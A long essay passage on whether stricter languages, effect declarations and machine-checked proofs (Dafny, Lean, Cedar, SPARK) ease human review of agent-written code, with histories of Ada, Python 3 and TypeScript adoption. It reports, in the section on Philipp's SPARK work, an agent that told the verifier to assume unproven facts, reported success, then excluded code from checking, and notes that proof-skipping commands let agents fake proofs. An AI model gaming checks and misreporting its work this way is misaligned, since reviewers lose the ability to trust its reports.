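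Having an agent port missing libraries, as Ronacher suggests, works better for the author than for the reviewer, because the port is new code that somebody has to check. Users have already found many of the faults in a library that thousands of companies have used for ten years, while a new port has no such record, even if the agent followed the original closely. However, a small port may contain only the functions a project needs, and it doesn't expose the project to whoever controls the original package.

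For oversight, the most important objection to a new language is that reviewers may not be able to read it. Mark Seemann (2026) argues in *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?* that if you intend to keep an eye on what a model writes, it is reasonable to pick a language you know. But for code that people won't read, Seemann favours a new language with as many automatic checks as possible, even ones that human programmers would find inconvenient.

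So the choice of language depends on what people will still read. If they read only headers and tests, they have much less to learn, and a few days' practice might be enough. But the missing maximum in `lateFee` is a fault in the body. Unless a condition or test includes the rule, a reviewer has to understand the body to notice the fault, and people tend to miss things in a language they barely know.

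An agent could translate the code into a language the reviewer knows, but the reviewer would have to trust the translation. Zero's compiler already generates text from a graph, so it could in principle also generate a version in a more familiar syntax. This seems better than using an agent because the compiler would translate the code the same way each time, while an AI model might not.

### Go and the one thing it lacks

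Most new languages never spread beyond their first users, so a team that wants code its reviewers can read might do better with an established one. Google's Balahan and Seroter argue that Go's designers prioritized ease of reading over ease of writing long before agents existed. They expect a model to use a messy mixture when a language offers a dozen ways to express the same thing, leaving the reviewer to work out whether each difference means anything. Go offers few alternatives, and its programmers often say they can't tell which colleague wrote a piece of code. This uniformity has a drawback on teams that use agents, because reviewers can't tell from the style whether a person wrote the code.

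Ronacher praises several parts of Go too, and it already meets most of the criteria:

| Criterion | Go |
|---|---|
| Explicit types | Yes in function headers; the compiler often infers local variables |
| Local reasoning | Mostly; there are no macros, and packages can't depend on each other in a circle |
| Searchable names | Yes, with rare exceptions |
| Declared effects | No |
| One command that passes or fails | Nearly; code with type errors doesn't build, but tests are a separate command |

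Go also has a large standard library. Balahan and Seroter point out that this reduces an agent's need for outside packages, and that models sometimes suggest packages that are outdated, abandoned or even malicious. They also stress Go's stability. Google has promised that code written for the first version will keep compiling and that it will never release an incompatible Go 2. A reviewer who learned Go ten years ago can still use that knowledge. Zero, by contrast, was released in May 2026, and by InfoQ's report in August it had changed its syntax and then twice changed the form in which its compiler takes programs.

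The important gap is declared effects. Nothing in the header of a Go function shows whether it reads the clock or opens a network connection. A team can get part of the benefit by passing such things in as parameters:

```go
func LateFee(inv Invoice, now time.Time) float64
```

A test can now supply any date, and a reviewer can see that the fee depends on the time. To stop an agent from reading the clock directly, the team can set an automatic style checker to reject `time.Now` everywhere except in the file that starts the program. The same checker can restrict network and database packages to a few folders. This takes perhaps a day or two to set up, while adopting a new language would take months. Reviewers can also keep reading code they understand.

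The rules cover only the team's own code. An outside package can still read the clock or contact a server, and the header of the function that calls it won't show this. Closing that gap requires either a language whose compiler applies effect declarations to packages too, or runtime limits on what the whole program can access.

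## Machine-checked proofs and the review of specifications instead of code

Effect declarations and runtime limits control what a program can access, but `lateFee` could comply with them and still overcharge customers. A machine-checked proof can rule out that kind of mistake. A person approves a specification, an AI writes the code and a proof that it meets the specification, and a checker accepts or rejects the result. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes an optimistic scenario in which the reviewer reads a 25-line specification instead of 5,000 lines of an agent's code.

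### A sorting function that returns nothing

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A first attempt at specifying a sorting function in Dafny might look like this:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The function takes a list of whole numbers, `a`, and returns another, `b`, whose length is written `|b|`. The `ensures` line requires the output to be in order, meaning that whenever position i comes before position j, the item at i is no larger than the item at j. The body ignores its input and returns an empty list. Dafny accepts this because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order.

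The specification also has to tie the output to the input. Requiring the same length isn't enough, because a list of zeros would pass. Requiring the same values isn't enough either, because [3, 1, 3] could come back as [1, 3]. This clause repairs the specification:

```dafny
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset records how often each value occurs and ignores the order. With both clauses, the only acceptable output for [3, 1, 3] is [1, 3, 3], and Dafny rejects the empty list. An agent might then write this body, which inserts each item at its proper place in `b`:

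```dafny
{
  b := [];
  for n := 0 to |a|
    invariant forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
    invariant multiset(b) == multiset(a[..n])
  {
    var k := 0;
    while k < |b| && b[k] < a[n]
      invariant 0 <= k <= |b|
      invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> b[i] < a[n]
    { k := k + 1; }
    assert a[..n+1] == a[..n] + [a[n]];
    assert b == b[..k] + b[k..];
    b := b[..k] + [a[n]] + b[k..];
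  }
  assert a[..|a|] == a;
}
```

A loop can run any number of times, so Dafny can't check each pass separately. Instead it relies on invariants, statements that hold before the loop starts and after every pass. The outer loop's invariants are that `b` is in order and contains exactly the first n items of `a`. Dafny checks that they hold at the start, when `b` is empty, and that any pass preserves them. They must therefore hold at the end, when n has reached the length of `a`, and at that point they imply both promises in the header. Dafny turns each step of this argument into a logical formula and sends it to Z3, the automatic prover that Vera also uses. If Z3 can't prove a formula, the agent gets an error and tries again.

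A reviewer who trusts the verifier needs to read only the header. If an agent later replaces the body with several hundred lines of faster code, the header stays the same, so the reviewer doesn't have to read anything new to check correctness.

Verus adds similar specifications to Rust. In Lean, users usually spell out more of the proof themselves, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Dafny's users have to trust more software than Lean's, including Z3. All three languages have ways to skip a proof. In Dafny, `assume` makes the verifier take a statement as true, and in Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. A team has to reject these automatically, because an agent could otherwise use them to "prove" anything.

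### Cedar, a proved model beside tested code

Cedar, Amazon's language for authorization rules, is a good example of verification in a deployed product. The rules determine who may do what in an application. The company that charges late fees might write:

```
permit (principal in Team::"billing", action == Action::"WaiveFee", resource);
forbid (principal in Team::"interns", action == Action::"WaiveFee", resource);
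```

An intern on the billing team matches both rules, and Cedar denies the request because a `forbid` rule always overrides a `permit` rule. A fault in the engine that applies these rules could expose data in every application that uses it.

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, explain that the team wrote the engine twice. The first version is a short, readable model in Lean, which serves as the specification. The second is the production code in Rust, with optimizations and helpful error messages. The team proved seven properties of the model:

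- If any `forbid` rule applies, Cedar denies the request.
- If no `permit` rule applies, Cedar denies the request.
- If Cedar allows a request, some `permit` rule applied.
- The order of the rules, and any duplicates, make no difference.
- Cedar can look only at the rules relevant to a request and still reach the same decision.
- Rules that pass Cedar's validator, a type checker for rules, never cause a type error when they run.
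- Every function finishes.

The team then compared the two versions by testing. Every day, a program generates millions of random rules and requests, runs them through both versions, and reports any disagreement.

| Component | Lean model (lines) | Lean proofs (lines) | Rust production code (lines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and authorizer | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
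| Custom sets and maps | 244 | 681 | none |
| Parser | none | none | 4,114 |

Overall, the team wrote about 3.4 lines of proof per line of model, and most of the proof was for the validator. The components that allow or deny requests needed only 347 lines of proof. These counts leave out the work of building the test generators, which the team had to redesign because early versions mostly tested error handling.

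Attempting the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator. One made it run forever on certain inputs, which random testing was extremely unlikely to hit. Testing found 21 more bugs, ten of them through disagreements between the model and the Rust code. In one case the model was at fault because it rejected a valid internet address.

The proofs don't cover the Rust code, which is what customers run. They also don't cover the parser, partly because the team wasn't sure what there was to prove about it. Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that their testing missed, two of them in the Rust evaluator, which does have a model. One was in the `in` operator, which determines whether someone belongs to a team, so a correct model and millions of tests still let through a mistake in a core part of an access-control system.

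The team could have closed this gap by running the Lean code in production. They decided against it because Lean has few libraries and developers, and because faults in the C code that Lean generates are hard to trace. Tools for verifying Rust directly weren't yet good enough. Speed doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. In the comparison tests, the Lean model took a median of 6 microseconds per request, compared with 10 for the Rust code. *Cedar* (2024) measured the Rust code at about 29 to 35 times as fast as OpenFGA, a competing system.

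Cedar shows that the method works in a real product, but not how well it works with agents, because people built Cedar. The same comparison tests would apply to agent-written Rust code. A reviewer could then concentrate on the model, which is about a seventh as long as the Rust code it covers, but would still have some reason to read the Rust.

### How well AI writes verified code

In September 2025, AI models could verify many small programs, but their success depended heavily on the language. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models thousands of formal specifications and asked for code with proofs. They call this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding" from an informal description. 82% of the Dafny tasks were solved by at least one model, compared with 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. The best single model in each language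 solved 68%, 31% and 18%. *AlgoVeri* later set the same 77 algorithms with identical requirements in all three languages and found the same ranking, so easier tasks don't fully explain Dafny's lead.

Agents have since come close to solving the small tasks. In the first evaluation of CLEVER, a set of 161 short Lean problems, models completed one problem from English description to proved code. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reran the evaluation with newer agents, which completed up to 96% of the problems whose materials were sound. In DafnyBench, the program already exists and the AI only has to get it through the verifier. The best model scored 68% in June 2024, and *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reached 92.7%.

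Whole projects are harder to write and prove. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 minutes for each of 43 multi-file Lean projects adapted from real software. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the individual specifications but finished only 27 projects. The unfinished parts mostly depended on a few facts about the whole project that the agent never worked out. In five runs, agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specification. A reviewer who relies on proofs therefore still has to check speed or state it as a requirement.

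Models have improved since that test. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) lists four systems with perfect scores on formally verified mathematics by late October 2026, and in November AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of major open problems. Writing proofs is therefore unlikely to remain the main obstacle for long. But most software lacks the precise, agreed statement that an open problem in mathematics usually has.

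### Kleppmann's prediction, a year later

In December 2025, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*). He argues that for most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. Proving the seL4 operating-system kernel correct took 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line of code. AI could make proofs far cheaper, and it wouldn't matter if a model wrote a nonsensical proof, because the checker would reject it.

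Kleppmann argues that AI also increases the demand for proofs, since he would rather see AI-written code proved correct than have people review it. People might eventually ignore the code, as they already ignore the machine code that compilers produce. He accepts that writing the right specification would become the hard part, but considers this much easier than writing proofs by hand. He expects culture to become the limiting factor.

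Kleppmann was right about cost, at least for experts. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, MIT's teaching operating system:

| | seL4, as of 2009 | xv6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code verified | 8,700 lines | 6,657 lines |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| Effort | 20 person-years | 102 days, two authors |

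If both authors worked on it every day, they spent about 0.6 person-years, roughly a thirty-fifth of the effort for seL4. The comparison is rough because the kernels and the theorems differ. The authors are also leading specialists who designed the overall approach, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. But they didn't have to read the 1.6 million lines of proof. The work exposed 11 bugs in code that MIT students had been reading for years, and some of those bugs could crash the kernel.

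The xv6 theorem has a gap much like the one in the first version of `Sort`. It describes which outputs are legal after a user types a command but doesn't require any output, so a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich confirmed that the system does print output by running it. They did not prove that one program can't read another's data.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports a similar fall in human effort for security software in SPARK, a verifiable subset of the language Ada. In the only comparison, an encryption component took about six hours of supervision, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer. When an agent couldn't complete a proof, it cheated by telling the verifier to assume the missing facts, then reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded parts of the code from verification instead. Some code,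 such as network access, legitimately needs exclusions, so Philipp couldn't ban them entirely and a person had to keep checking.

All of this software is in operating systems, cryptography or access control, where people were already willing to pay for proofs. Verification has become much cheaper there, but the mainstream adoption Kleppmann predicted hasn't happened yet.

### How well people read specifications

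Reviewing specifications instead of code only works if reviewers understand the specifications. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understand linear temporal logic, a notation for describing how systems behave over time. They began the project after a speaker made a mistake while introducing the notation at a research talk and nobody in the audience noticed.

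In this notation, `always x` means that x holds now and at every later moment. Suppose an agent writes this rule for late fees:

```
overdue => fee_charged
```

The rule seems to require a fee on every overdue invoice, but without `always` in front, it applies only to the first moment. An invoice that isn't overdue when the system starts satisfies the rule forever, however late the customer pays. Leaving out `always` was the most common mistake when people wrote formulas.

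| Participants | Wrong when turning a formula into English | Wrong when turning English into a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Many participants also misread `until`. The formula `remind until paid` is true only if the customer eventually pays, but half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 in 2022 missed this kind of requirement.

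Dafny's conditions look more like ordinary code than temporal logic does, so programmers may read them more accurately. The test formulas were very short, though. If a reviewer misreads 15% of formulas, independently of each other, the chance of reading ten formulas correctly is only about 20%. The error rate was about half as high for reading as for writing, which supports letting agents write specifications and people review them. But the test gave people complete formulas, so it didn't measure whether they would notice that a specification had left out a whole requirement, as the first version of `Sort` did.

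### Specifications that leave too much out

Missing requirements are common even when specialists write the specification. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 human-written reference specifications in the CLEVER benchmark, and its creators accepted every finding. In a sample of successful solutions, Bursuc and colleagues judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated.

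AI agents have the same trouble with real software. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for 500 bug reports and feature requests from public Python projects. One report was about charts that cut off part of the data. Its specification requires the chart's bounds to contain every point, and each side of the bounds to touch a point. Without the second requirement, a huge, nearly empty chart would pass.

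About a quarter of the fixes by Claude Opus 4.8 that passed every test were flawed. Giving the agent a correct formal specification raised its success rate from 85% to 95%. But when the agent had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. Most of those that failed covered only part of the required behaviour. The 95% is probably too high for everyday work, because the process that produced the correct specifications had access to the known fix and its tests.

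A specification can also be missing. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an earlier system that writes Dafny programs, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of them on one set of tasks. About 95% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` clause, so Dafny had checked that they finish and don't crash, but not that they give the right answer. The system's instructions hadn't asked for such clauses, so the agent wasn't cheating, but a reviewer who saw only the word "verified" would be badly misled. In the researchers' own system, every program had to include a guarantee from a separate specification, but 11% to 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests.

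### Programs with no short specification

Proofs save the most reading when the requirement is short and the code is long, as with a fast sorting algorithm. For much business software, the two are about the same length. In whole cents, rounded down, the complete rule for `lateFee` is

fee = total × min(days, 20) ÷ 100

A correct function would contain little more than this formula. With a proof, the reviewer would read the formula in the specification instead of in the code, which would save almost no effort. A rule that states only the 20% maximum is shorter, but a function that always returns zero also satisfies it. Such partial rules are useful as an extra check, but the reviewer still has to read the code.

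Other requirements are hard to write down. Philipp's project included a chat program, and no proof could establish that its interface was smooth or pleasant to look at. Some requirements sound precise but turn out to be ambiguous when somebody tries to specify them. Cedar once had a function for the length of a text, but testing showed that the model and the Rust code counted different things, such as bytes and characters, which ordinary review could easily have missed. The team concluded that the function would confuse users and removed it.

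Even without a specification of what a program is for, a verifier can usefully prove that the program never crashes or reads beyond the end of a list. Most of Philipp's collection has only this kind of proof, which would answer one of the reviewer's five questions about `lateFee` but doesn't show that a program does what it is meant to do. Philipp's agent swapped two fields when it derived the keys for an encrypted connection, and every proof still succeeded. The mistake surfaced only when the program exchanged messages with an established one.

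### Whether the review load falls or moves

Kleppmann was right that the work moves to the specification, and Cedar gives an idea of how much review might remain. Its model is about a seventh as long as the Rust code for the same components. If a reviewer could read only the model, total review time would fall by half even if each line took about three and a half times as long as a line of Rust. That would offset the doubled review load at the company that doubled its output. Nobody seems to have measured how long a line of specification takes to review, and for code like `lateFee`, reviewing the specification instead would save little time.

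Machine-checked proofs should save more review time on changes that leave the specification alone, such as making existing code faster or tidier. A team could merge these without a human checking that they are correct, if CI confirms that the proof covers the changed code and uses no commands that make the checker accept unproven claims. Reviewers would read changes to specifications closely, because a weakened guarantee there could let faulty code through everywhere else.

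Reviewers would also need help spotting what a specification leaves out. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) argues that reviewing and testing specifications matters more than ever, because a proof checker can't catch mistakes in them. To test their specifications, Ma and colleagues already check that the old, faulty code fails the new specification, and they have AI auditors try to write wrong programs that satisfy it.

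A review tool could show the result of such an attack beside each specification. For the first version of `Sort`, it would show a program that returns an empty list, and even a reviewer who doesn't know formal notation could tell that the specification was missing something.

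## Ada, Python 3 and TypeScript: how earlier language changes went

Stricter languages, effect declarations and specifications help reviewers only if programmers adopt them. Three major language changes took different routes to adoption. The US Defense Department ordered its contractors to use Ada. Python's developers released a version that broke existing programs. Microsoft built TypeScript so that a team could convert its JavaScript one file at a time.

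### Ada, adoption by order

In the 1970s, the Defense Department's software used at least 450 languages and dialects, by a widely cited estimate. Often only a system's original developer could maintain it. The department commissioned Ada as a common replacement, mainly for software embedded in weapons and other equipment. Ada's compiler checks types strictly, and an Ada program checks as it runs that it doesn't read past the end of a list.

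Ada came out in 1980. In 1983 the US Department of Defense required it for all new mission-critical software, and in 1987 it extended the requirement to most of the software it bought or wrote. Projects needed a waiver from a very senior office to use another language.

Many projects ignored the Defense Department's Ada rule, according to the National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a study the department requested. Officials had granted only 31 waivers since 1992, and they approved most requests, so few projects can have asked for one. Yet in 1994 only a third of the mission-critical code in conventional languages was in Ada, and 22% was in C, which the department had never approved. Some of that C was probably older than the rule, but not enough to explain so few waivers. Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996) reports that no Pentagon official had cracked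 down on developers who didn't request a waiver.

The waiver process also led to bad decisions by people who followed the rules. Some managers feared that requesting a waiver would reflect badly on them, so they used Ada where it wasn't cost-effective. Projects passed over useful tools for building graphical interfaces because the tools didn't produce Ada. The National Research Council doubted that the officials in charge had the expertise to judge all the requests they would have received if everyone had complied.

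Developers had practical reasons to avoid Ada. The first compilers were "large, slow, unreliable, and expensive", and good ones took several years to appear. Vendors of databases and other ready-made components usually supplied an interface for C, but the Ada version often came months or years later and cost more. Specialising in Ada was also a career risk, because fewer than 3% of the language requirements in a sample of 1996 job advertisements were for Ada, while C and C++ each had more than 23%. The commercial market had also grown so much that toolmakers no longer needed to follow the department's lead.

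Taxpayers paid for Ada, and so did contractors, who had to buy compilers and train staff. The 1995 revision alone cost the US Department of Defense an estimated $29 million to $35 million, and the original probably cost much more. The main benefit was supposed to be cheaper, more reliable software over decades of maintenance, which would mostly help the department rather than the engineers who had to learn the language.

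Unusually for a language change, several studies measured reliability:

| Kind of software | Defects per 1,000 lines of Ada | Defects per 1,000 lines of the alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Compilers and programming tools | 0.10 | C: 0.68 |
| NASA flight-dynamics software | 2.1 | Fortran: 4.8 |
| Embedded weapon systems | 0.3 | C: 0.8; C++: 0.6 |
| Military information systems | 3.0 | C: 6.0; C++: 4.0 |

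Lines of code in different languages do different amounts of work, so these figures need adjusting. The first row comes from a 1995 study by Stephen Zeigler of a product with more than a million lines in each language. Zeigler found that a feature took about 109 lines of Ada or 94 lines of C. The ratio of defects per feature is therefore

(0.68 × 94) ÷ (0.10 × 109) ≈ 5.9

in Ada's favour. That is a large difference, and Zeigler checked whether staff ability or the complexity of the code could explain it. But Zeigler worked for Rational, which sold Ada compilers, and the study covers one team of experienced people.

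Other evidence is less favourable to Ada. In telecommunications software, C++ had slightly fewer defects than Ada for the same amount of functionality. Boeing's suppliers wrote 70% of the new code for the 777 airliner in Ada, and Boeing found no correlation between a system's language and its number of problems. Both Zeigler and NASA concluded that other factors mattered more than the language, and NASA's list of them included code reading, a form of review.

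The National Research Council still judged Ada more reliable, but warned that the data were uneven and mostly unavailable to outsiders. Its committee included people from two companies that sold Ada products. The committee recommended keeping the Ada requirement for weapons and similar software, where few commercial products existed, and dropping it elsewhere. It also told the department to either spend about $15 million a year on Ada's tools and upkeep or drop the requirement altogether.

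The US Department of Defense abandoned its Ada mandate in April 1997, when Paige (1997) announced in *Use of the Ada Programming Language* that projects could choose any language on engineering grounds without a waiver. Keller reported in the defence trade press that a Rational executive thought this might help Ada, because many engineers disliked it for being compulsory. Ada survived in aviation and defence, and in SPARK, which Philipp's agents used.

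### Python 3, a break in compatibility

Python's developers could not order anyone to switch to a new version. They released Python 3 in December 2008 to correct early design mistakes, accepting that many existing programs would not run on it. The most important correction was to separate text from bytes, the raw numbers in which computers store and send data. Python 2 let programmers mix the two, which often worked for English text but failed on a name like Zoë.

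Some of the changes gave no error message. Suppose a Python program calculates a late fee in whole cents, and elsewhere checks a message that has just arrived over the network:

```python
fee = total * days / 100      # total is 1050 cents, days is 3

if message == "PAID":         # message holds bytes from the network
    close_invoice()
```

Python 2 rounds the fee down to 31 cents, while Python 3 gives 31.5. The second check succeeds in Python 2 if the bytes spell PAID, but in Python 3 bytes never equal text, so the program would leave every paid invoice open without raising an error. An automatic converter could make simple changes, such as adding brackets to `print` commands. But Python 2 code doesn't declare types, so the converter couldn't determine which variables held text and which held bytes.

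Dependencies made it harder still. A Python 3 program can't import a module that runs only on Python 2, so a team couldn't move its application until every library it used had moved. If an application uses 30 libraries, and each has independently a 95% chance of supporting Python 3, the chance that all of them do is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%.

Library maintainers, meanwhile, had little reason to hurry while their users were still on Python 2.

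Python's developers eventually made the change less abrupt. They had expected maintainers to convert their code with the automatic tool, but many found it easier to keep one set of files that ran on both Python 2 and Python 3. The developers made this more practical by restoring features that Python 3.0 had removed: an old way of marking text in Python 3.3 (2012) and a convenient way of building up bytes in Python 3.5 (2015). A library could support both versions for years, and its users could move when they were ready.

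A deadline also helped. In 2014 the developers postponed the end of support for Python 2 from 2015 to 2020, and this time they kept to the date. Big libraries then announced their own dates for dropping Python 2, and the web framework Django dropped it in December 2017. In the annual survey that the Python Software Foundation runs with the toolmaker JetBrains, 75% of respondents mainly used Python 3 in 2017, and 90% did in 2019. People who answer such surveys probably follow Python more closely than most, so companies with old internal programs were likely further behind. Red Hat kept supporting Python 2 for its Linux customers until 2024.

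The migration from Python 2 to Python 3 took more than eleven years, and there is no reliable figure for its total cost. Library maintainers, many of them volunteers, and companies whose programs already worked did much of the migration. People who learned Python later, and never had to deal with the old text rules, got much of the benefit. Some companies also gained directly, such as Instagram, which finished moving in 2017 and reported that its servers needed less processing power and memory. The main reason for breaking compatibility was to reduce text-handling bugs, but nobody seems to have measured whether Python 3 programs contain fewer of them.

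### TypeScript, one file at a time

Microsoft released TypeScript in 2012 for companies with very large JavaScript programs. Its lead designer, Anders Hejlsberg, recalls in GitHub's *TypeScript's rise in the AI era* (2025) that the team would have considered interest from a quarter of JavaScript programmers a success.

A team can begin by renaming a file from `late-fee.js` to `late-fee.ts` and leaving the code alone:

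```typescript
export function lateFee(invoice, days) {
  return invoice.total * 0.01 * Math.min(days, 20);
}
```

On lenient settings, the compiler treats both inputs as `any` and accepts the file. When somebody has time, they describe the data:

```typescript
interface Invoice { total: number }

export function lateFee(invoice: Invoice, days: number): number {
  return invoice.total * 0.01 * Math.min(days, 20);
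}
```

From then on, the compiler rejects any TypeScript file that passes in a value whose known type doesn't match an invoice. The rest of the program can stay in JavaScript. The compiler removes the types and produces ordinary JavaScript, so browsers and servers don't need to change. Existing JavaScript libraries also work from the start, and volunteers have written separate type descriptions for thousands of them.

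Persuading teams to adopt TypeScript is far easier than it was with Ada or Python 3, because the team that converts its files gets the benefit itself, often within hours. Its editor can now suggest the right field names and rename a function safely everywhere. Microsoft paid for the compiler and gives it away. Adopting Ada meant work for engineers, for savings that the department might see years later. Moving to Python 3 meant that maintainers had to change working libraries to get tidier text handling.

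Microsoft has also been careful not to break existing TypeScript code. When Hejlsberg's team rewrote the compiler in Go to make it ten times faster, they copied the old compiler's behaviour "down to the quirks".

GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2025), found that TypeScript overtook Python and JavaScript in August 2025 to become the most-used language on the code-hosting site, ranked by number of contributors. Linuxiac's *TypeScript Overtakes Python to Become GitHub’s #1 Programming Language in 2025* (2025) gives TypeScript 2.63 million contributors, up 66% in a year and about 42,000 (under 2%) ahead of Python. Most popular tools for starting a web project now create TypeScript files by default, so some of these contributors never chose the language.

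Rankings based on other measures differ. The TIOBE index, which counts web search results, still had Python first in October 2026 (*Indice TIOBE d'octobre 2026*, 2026). All such figures are also becoming weaker evidence of what people prefer. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests opened on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Rojas's account of that year's Octoverse (*GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, 2026). Some of a language's growth may now reflect what agents write when nobody specifies a language.

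There is little evidence that TypeScript made software more reliable, despite its popularity. GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built* argues that strong types catch errors in AI-written code early and "reduce review churn", but it offers no measurements of either. The best estimate is still Gao, Bird and Barr's figure of 15% of bugs caught, which would be a decent benefit for a conversion that takes little effort.

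Gradual adoption also leaves gaps that a reviewer has to know about. This line compiles even if the server sends the sum under `amount` instead of `total`:

```typescript
const invoice = JSON.parse(reply) as Invoice;
```

The types are gone by the time the program runs, so nothing compares the reply with the description, and `lateFee` again returns "not a number". A file ending in `.ts` may have precise types throughout or `any` on every line. Agents use `any` far more often than people do, so the spread of TypeScript is a weaker sign of how much checking happens than it was when people wrote most TypeScript code.

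### Why programmers choose a language

The largest study of how programmers choose languages suggests that TypeScript's compatibility mattered more than its types. *Empirical Analysis of Programming Language Adoption* (Meyerovich and Rabkin, 2013) combined several surveys with records of more than 200,000 projects on the hosting site SourceForge. In one survey, 1,679 people, mostly professional programmers, rated how strongly each of 14 factors had influenced the choice of language for their latest project.

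Open-source libraries ranked first, with more than 60% of respondents calling them a medium or strong influence. The next four factors all involved existing code or familiarity: extending code the team already had, a language already in use in the group, personal experience, and the team's experience. Safety and correctness ranked tenth, and simplicity ranked last, at 25%.

The project records are consistent with this. A language's overall popularity and a developer's previous use of it were enough to predict over 75% of language choices on SourceForge. Developers rarely moved from one language to another, such as from Ruby to Python, just because the two were similar. Six languages accounted for three quarters of all projects.

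The survey's results call for some caution because it dates from 2012 and people may not remember accurately what influenced them. Features could also have an indirect effect that the ranking misses. If a well-designed language attracts the people who write libraries, later users will truthfully say that they came for the libraries. A factor can also rank low because the languages people were considering hardly differed on it. For example, someone choosing between Java and C# had little reason to think about memory safety.

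The study also helps explain how a strict language can attract programmers who don't much care about strictness. Programmers valued types more for helping them express a design than for catching errors, and they trusted tests more than types. In an earlier paper, *Socio-PLT*, Meyerovich and Rabkin point out that many language features have benefits that programmers can't see directly or immediately. With TypeScript, programmers see better editor suggestions immediately and get the error checking along with them. A language that only makes review easier is harder to promote, because the author does the extra work and a colleague gets the benefit.

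Respondents at larger companies gave more weight to correctness and to existing code. Meyerovich and Rabkin suspect that small companies are more willing to try an incompatible language, while large ones would value a compatible improvement more. Android is consistent with this, since Google added Rust alongside the existing C++ code instead of replacing it.

### Which obstacles agents remove

The study asked people about code that people would write. Agents change how much several of these obstacles matter:

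| Obstacle | Where it was most important | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Converting old code | Python 3 | Much less labour to write, some new labour to check |
| Missing libraries and tools | Ada | Much easier to fill the gaps |
| Authors' skills and careers | Ada | Mostly gone |
| Reviewers' familiarity | Ada and Python 3, to a lesser degree | Little change, possibly worse |
| Coordination among projects | Python 3 | Little change |
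| Old programs that must keep running | All three | Easier to test, still a constraint |

Agents can now write missing libraries, which is a big change because missing libraries ranked as the most important factor in 2012. A defence contractor waiting two years for an Ada interface to a database could now have an agent write one, probably in a day or so. Agents have also ported whole programs, such as Bun. Hejlsberg argues that AI puts new languages at a disadvantage, because models write best in the languages most common in their training data. Tests by Wu and colleagues and by Allan suggest that this argument is weaker now than it was in 2025.

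A port also has to be checked. In 1997 the National Research Council saw no quick or cheap way to translate the defence department's 50 million lines of Ada. Suppose agents did it today for almost nothing, and people read the result once at 300 lines an hour. The reading would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly 90 person-years, and would cost $17 million at $100 an hour. A defence department could afford that, and it is close to what the committee wanted to spend on Ada's upkeep each year, before inflation. But a single reading wouldn't establish that the new code behaves like the old code, which is what matters in a weapon system.

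Hejlsberg suggests reducing how much code reviewers must read by having an AI write a translation program instead of translating half a million lines directly. The AI might make something up partway through a direct translation, but a program treats the same construct the same way every time. Reviewers can then study the translator, which is much shorter, and spot-check its output. This works well if the two languages are similar. It would have helped less with Python 3's text changes, where the right translation depended on what each variable was for.

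The other obvious check is to run the old and new versions side by side, and agents make this easy to set up. It would expose the 31.5-cent fee if at least one test invoice comes out at a fractional number of cents. Somebody then has to decide whether the old rounding was intentional. The person who knew may have left years ago, and customers may rely on the old rounding even if it was an accident.

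Reviewers' unfamiliarity with a new language is a smaller obstacle than it may seem, at least for popular languages. A fifth of the programmers in Meyerovich and Rabkin's survey had learned their latest project's main language during that project, and people typically said that Python or PHP took a few months to learn well. But those people learned by writing code, and a reviewer whose agents do all the writing gets much less practice and may stay a beginner for longer. Boeing also concluded that it had underestimated how much retraining Ada required.

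Agents help least with coordination. If they had existed in 2009, an agent could have ported every major Python library to Python 3 within weeks, but each maintainer would still have needed to review the port, release it, and support two versions until users moved. Maintainers now face far more submissions than they did then, with agents opening 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 alone. A company could avoid the wait by porting private copies of the libraries, but it would then miss later security fixes to the originals unless it ported those too. A shared date that people believed in finally helped Python, and agreeing on one is still up to the maintainers.

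Mandating a language might work better today inside a single company. The Pentagon's Ada rule depended on managers asking for waivers, but they could use another language without asking. CI can reject a file in an unapproved language within seconds, and an AI agent has no career reason to avoid an unpopular language. The company would still need people who can tell a good exception from a bad one, and the Pentagon lacked such people.

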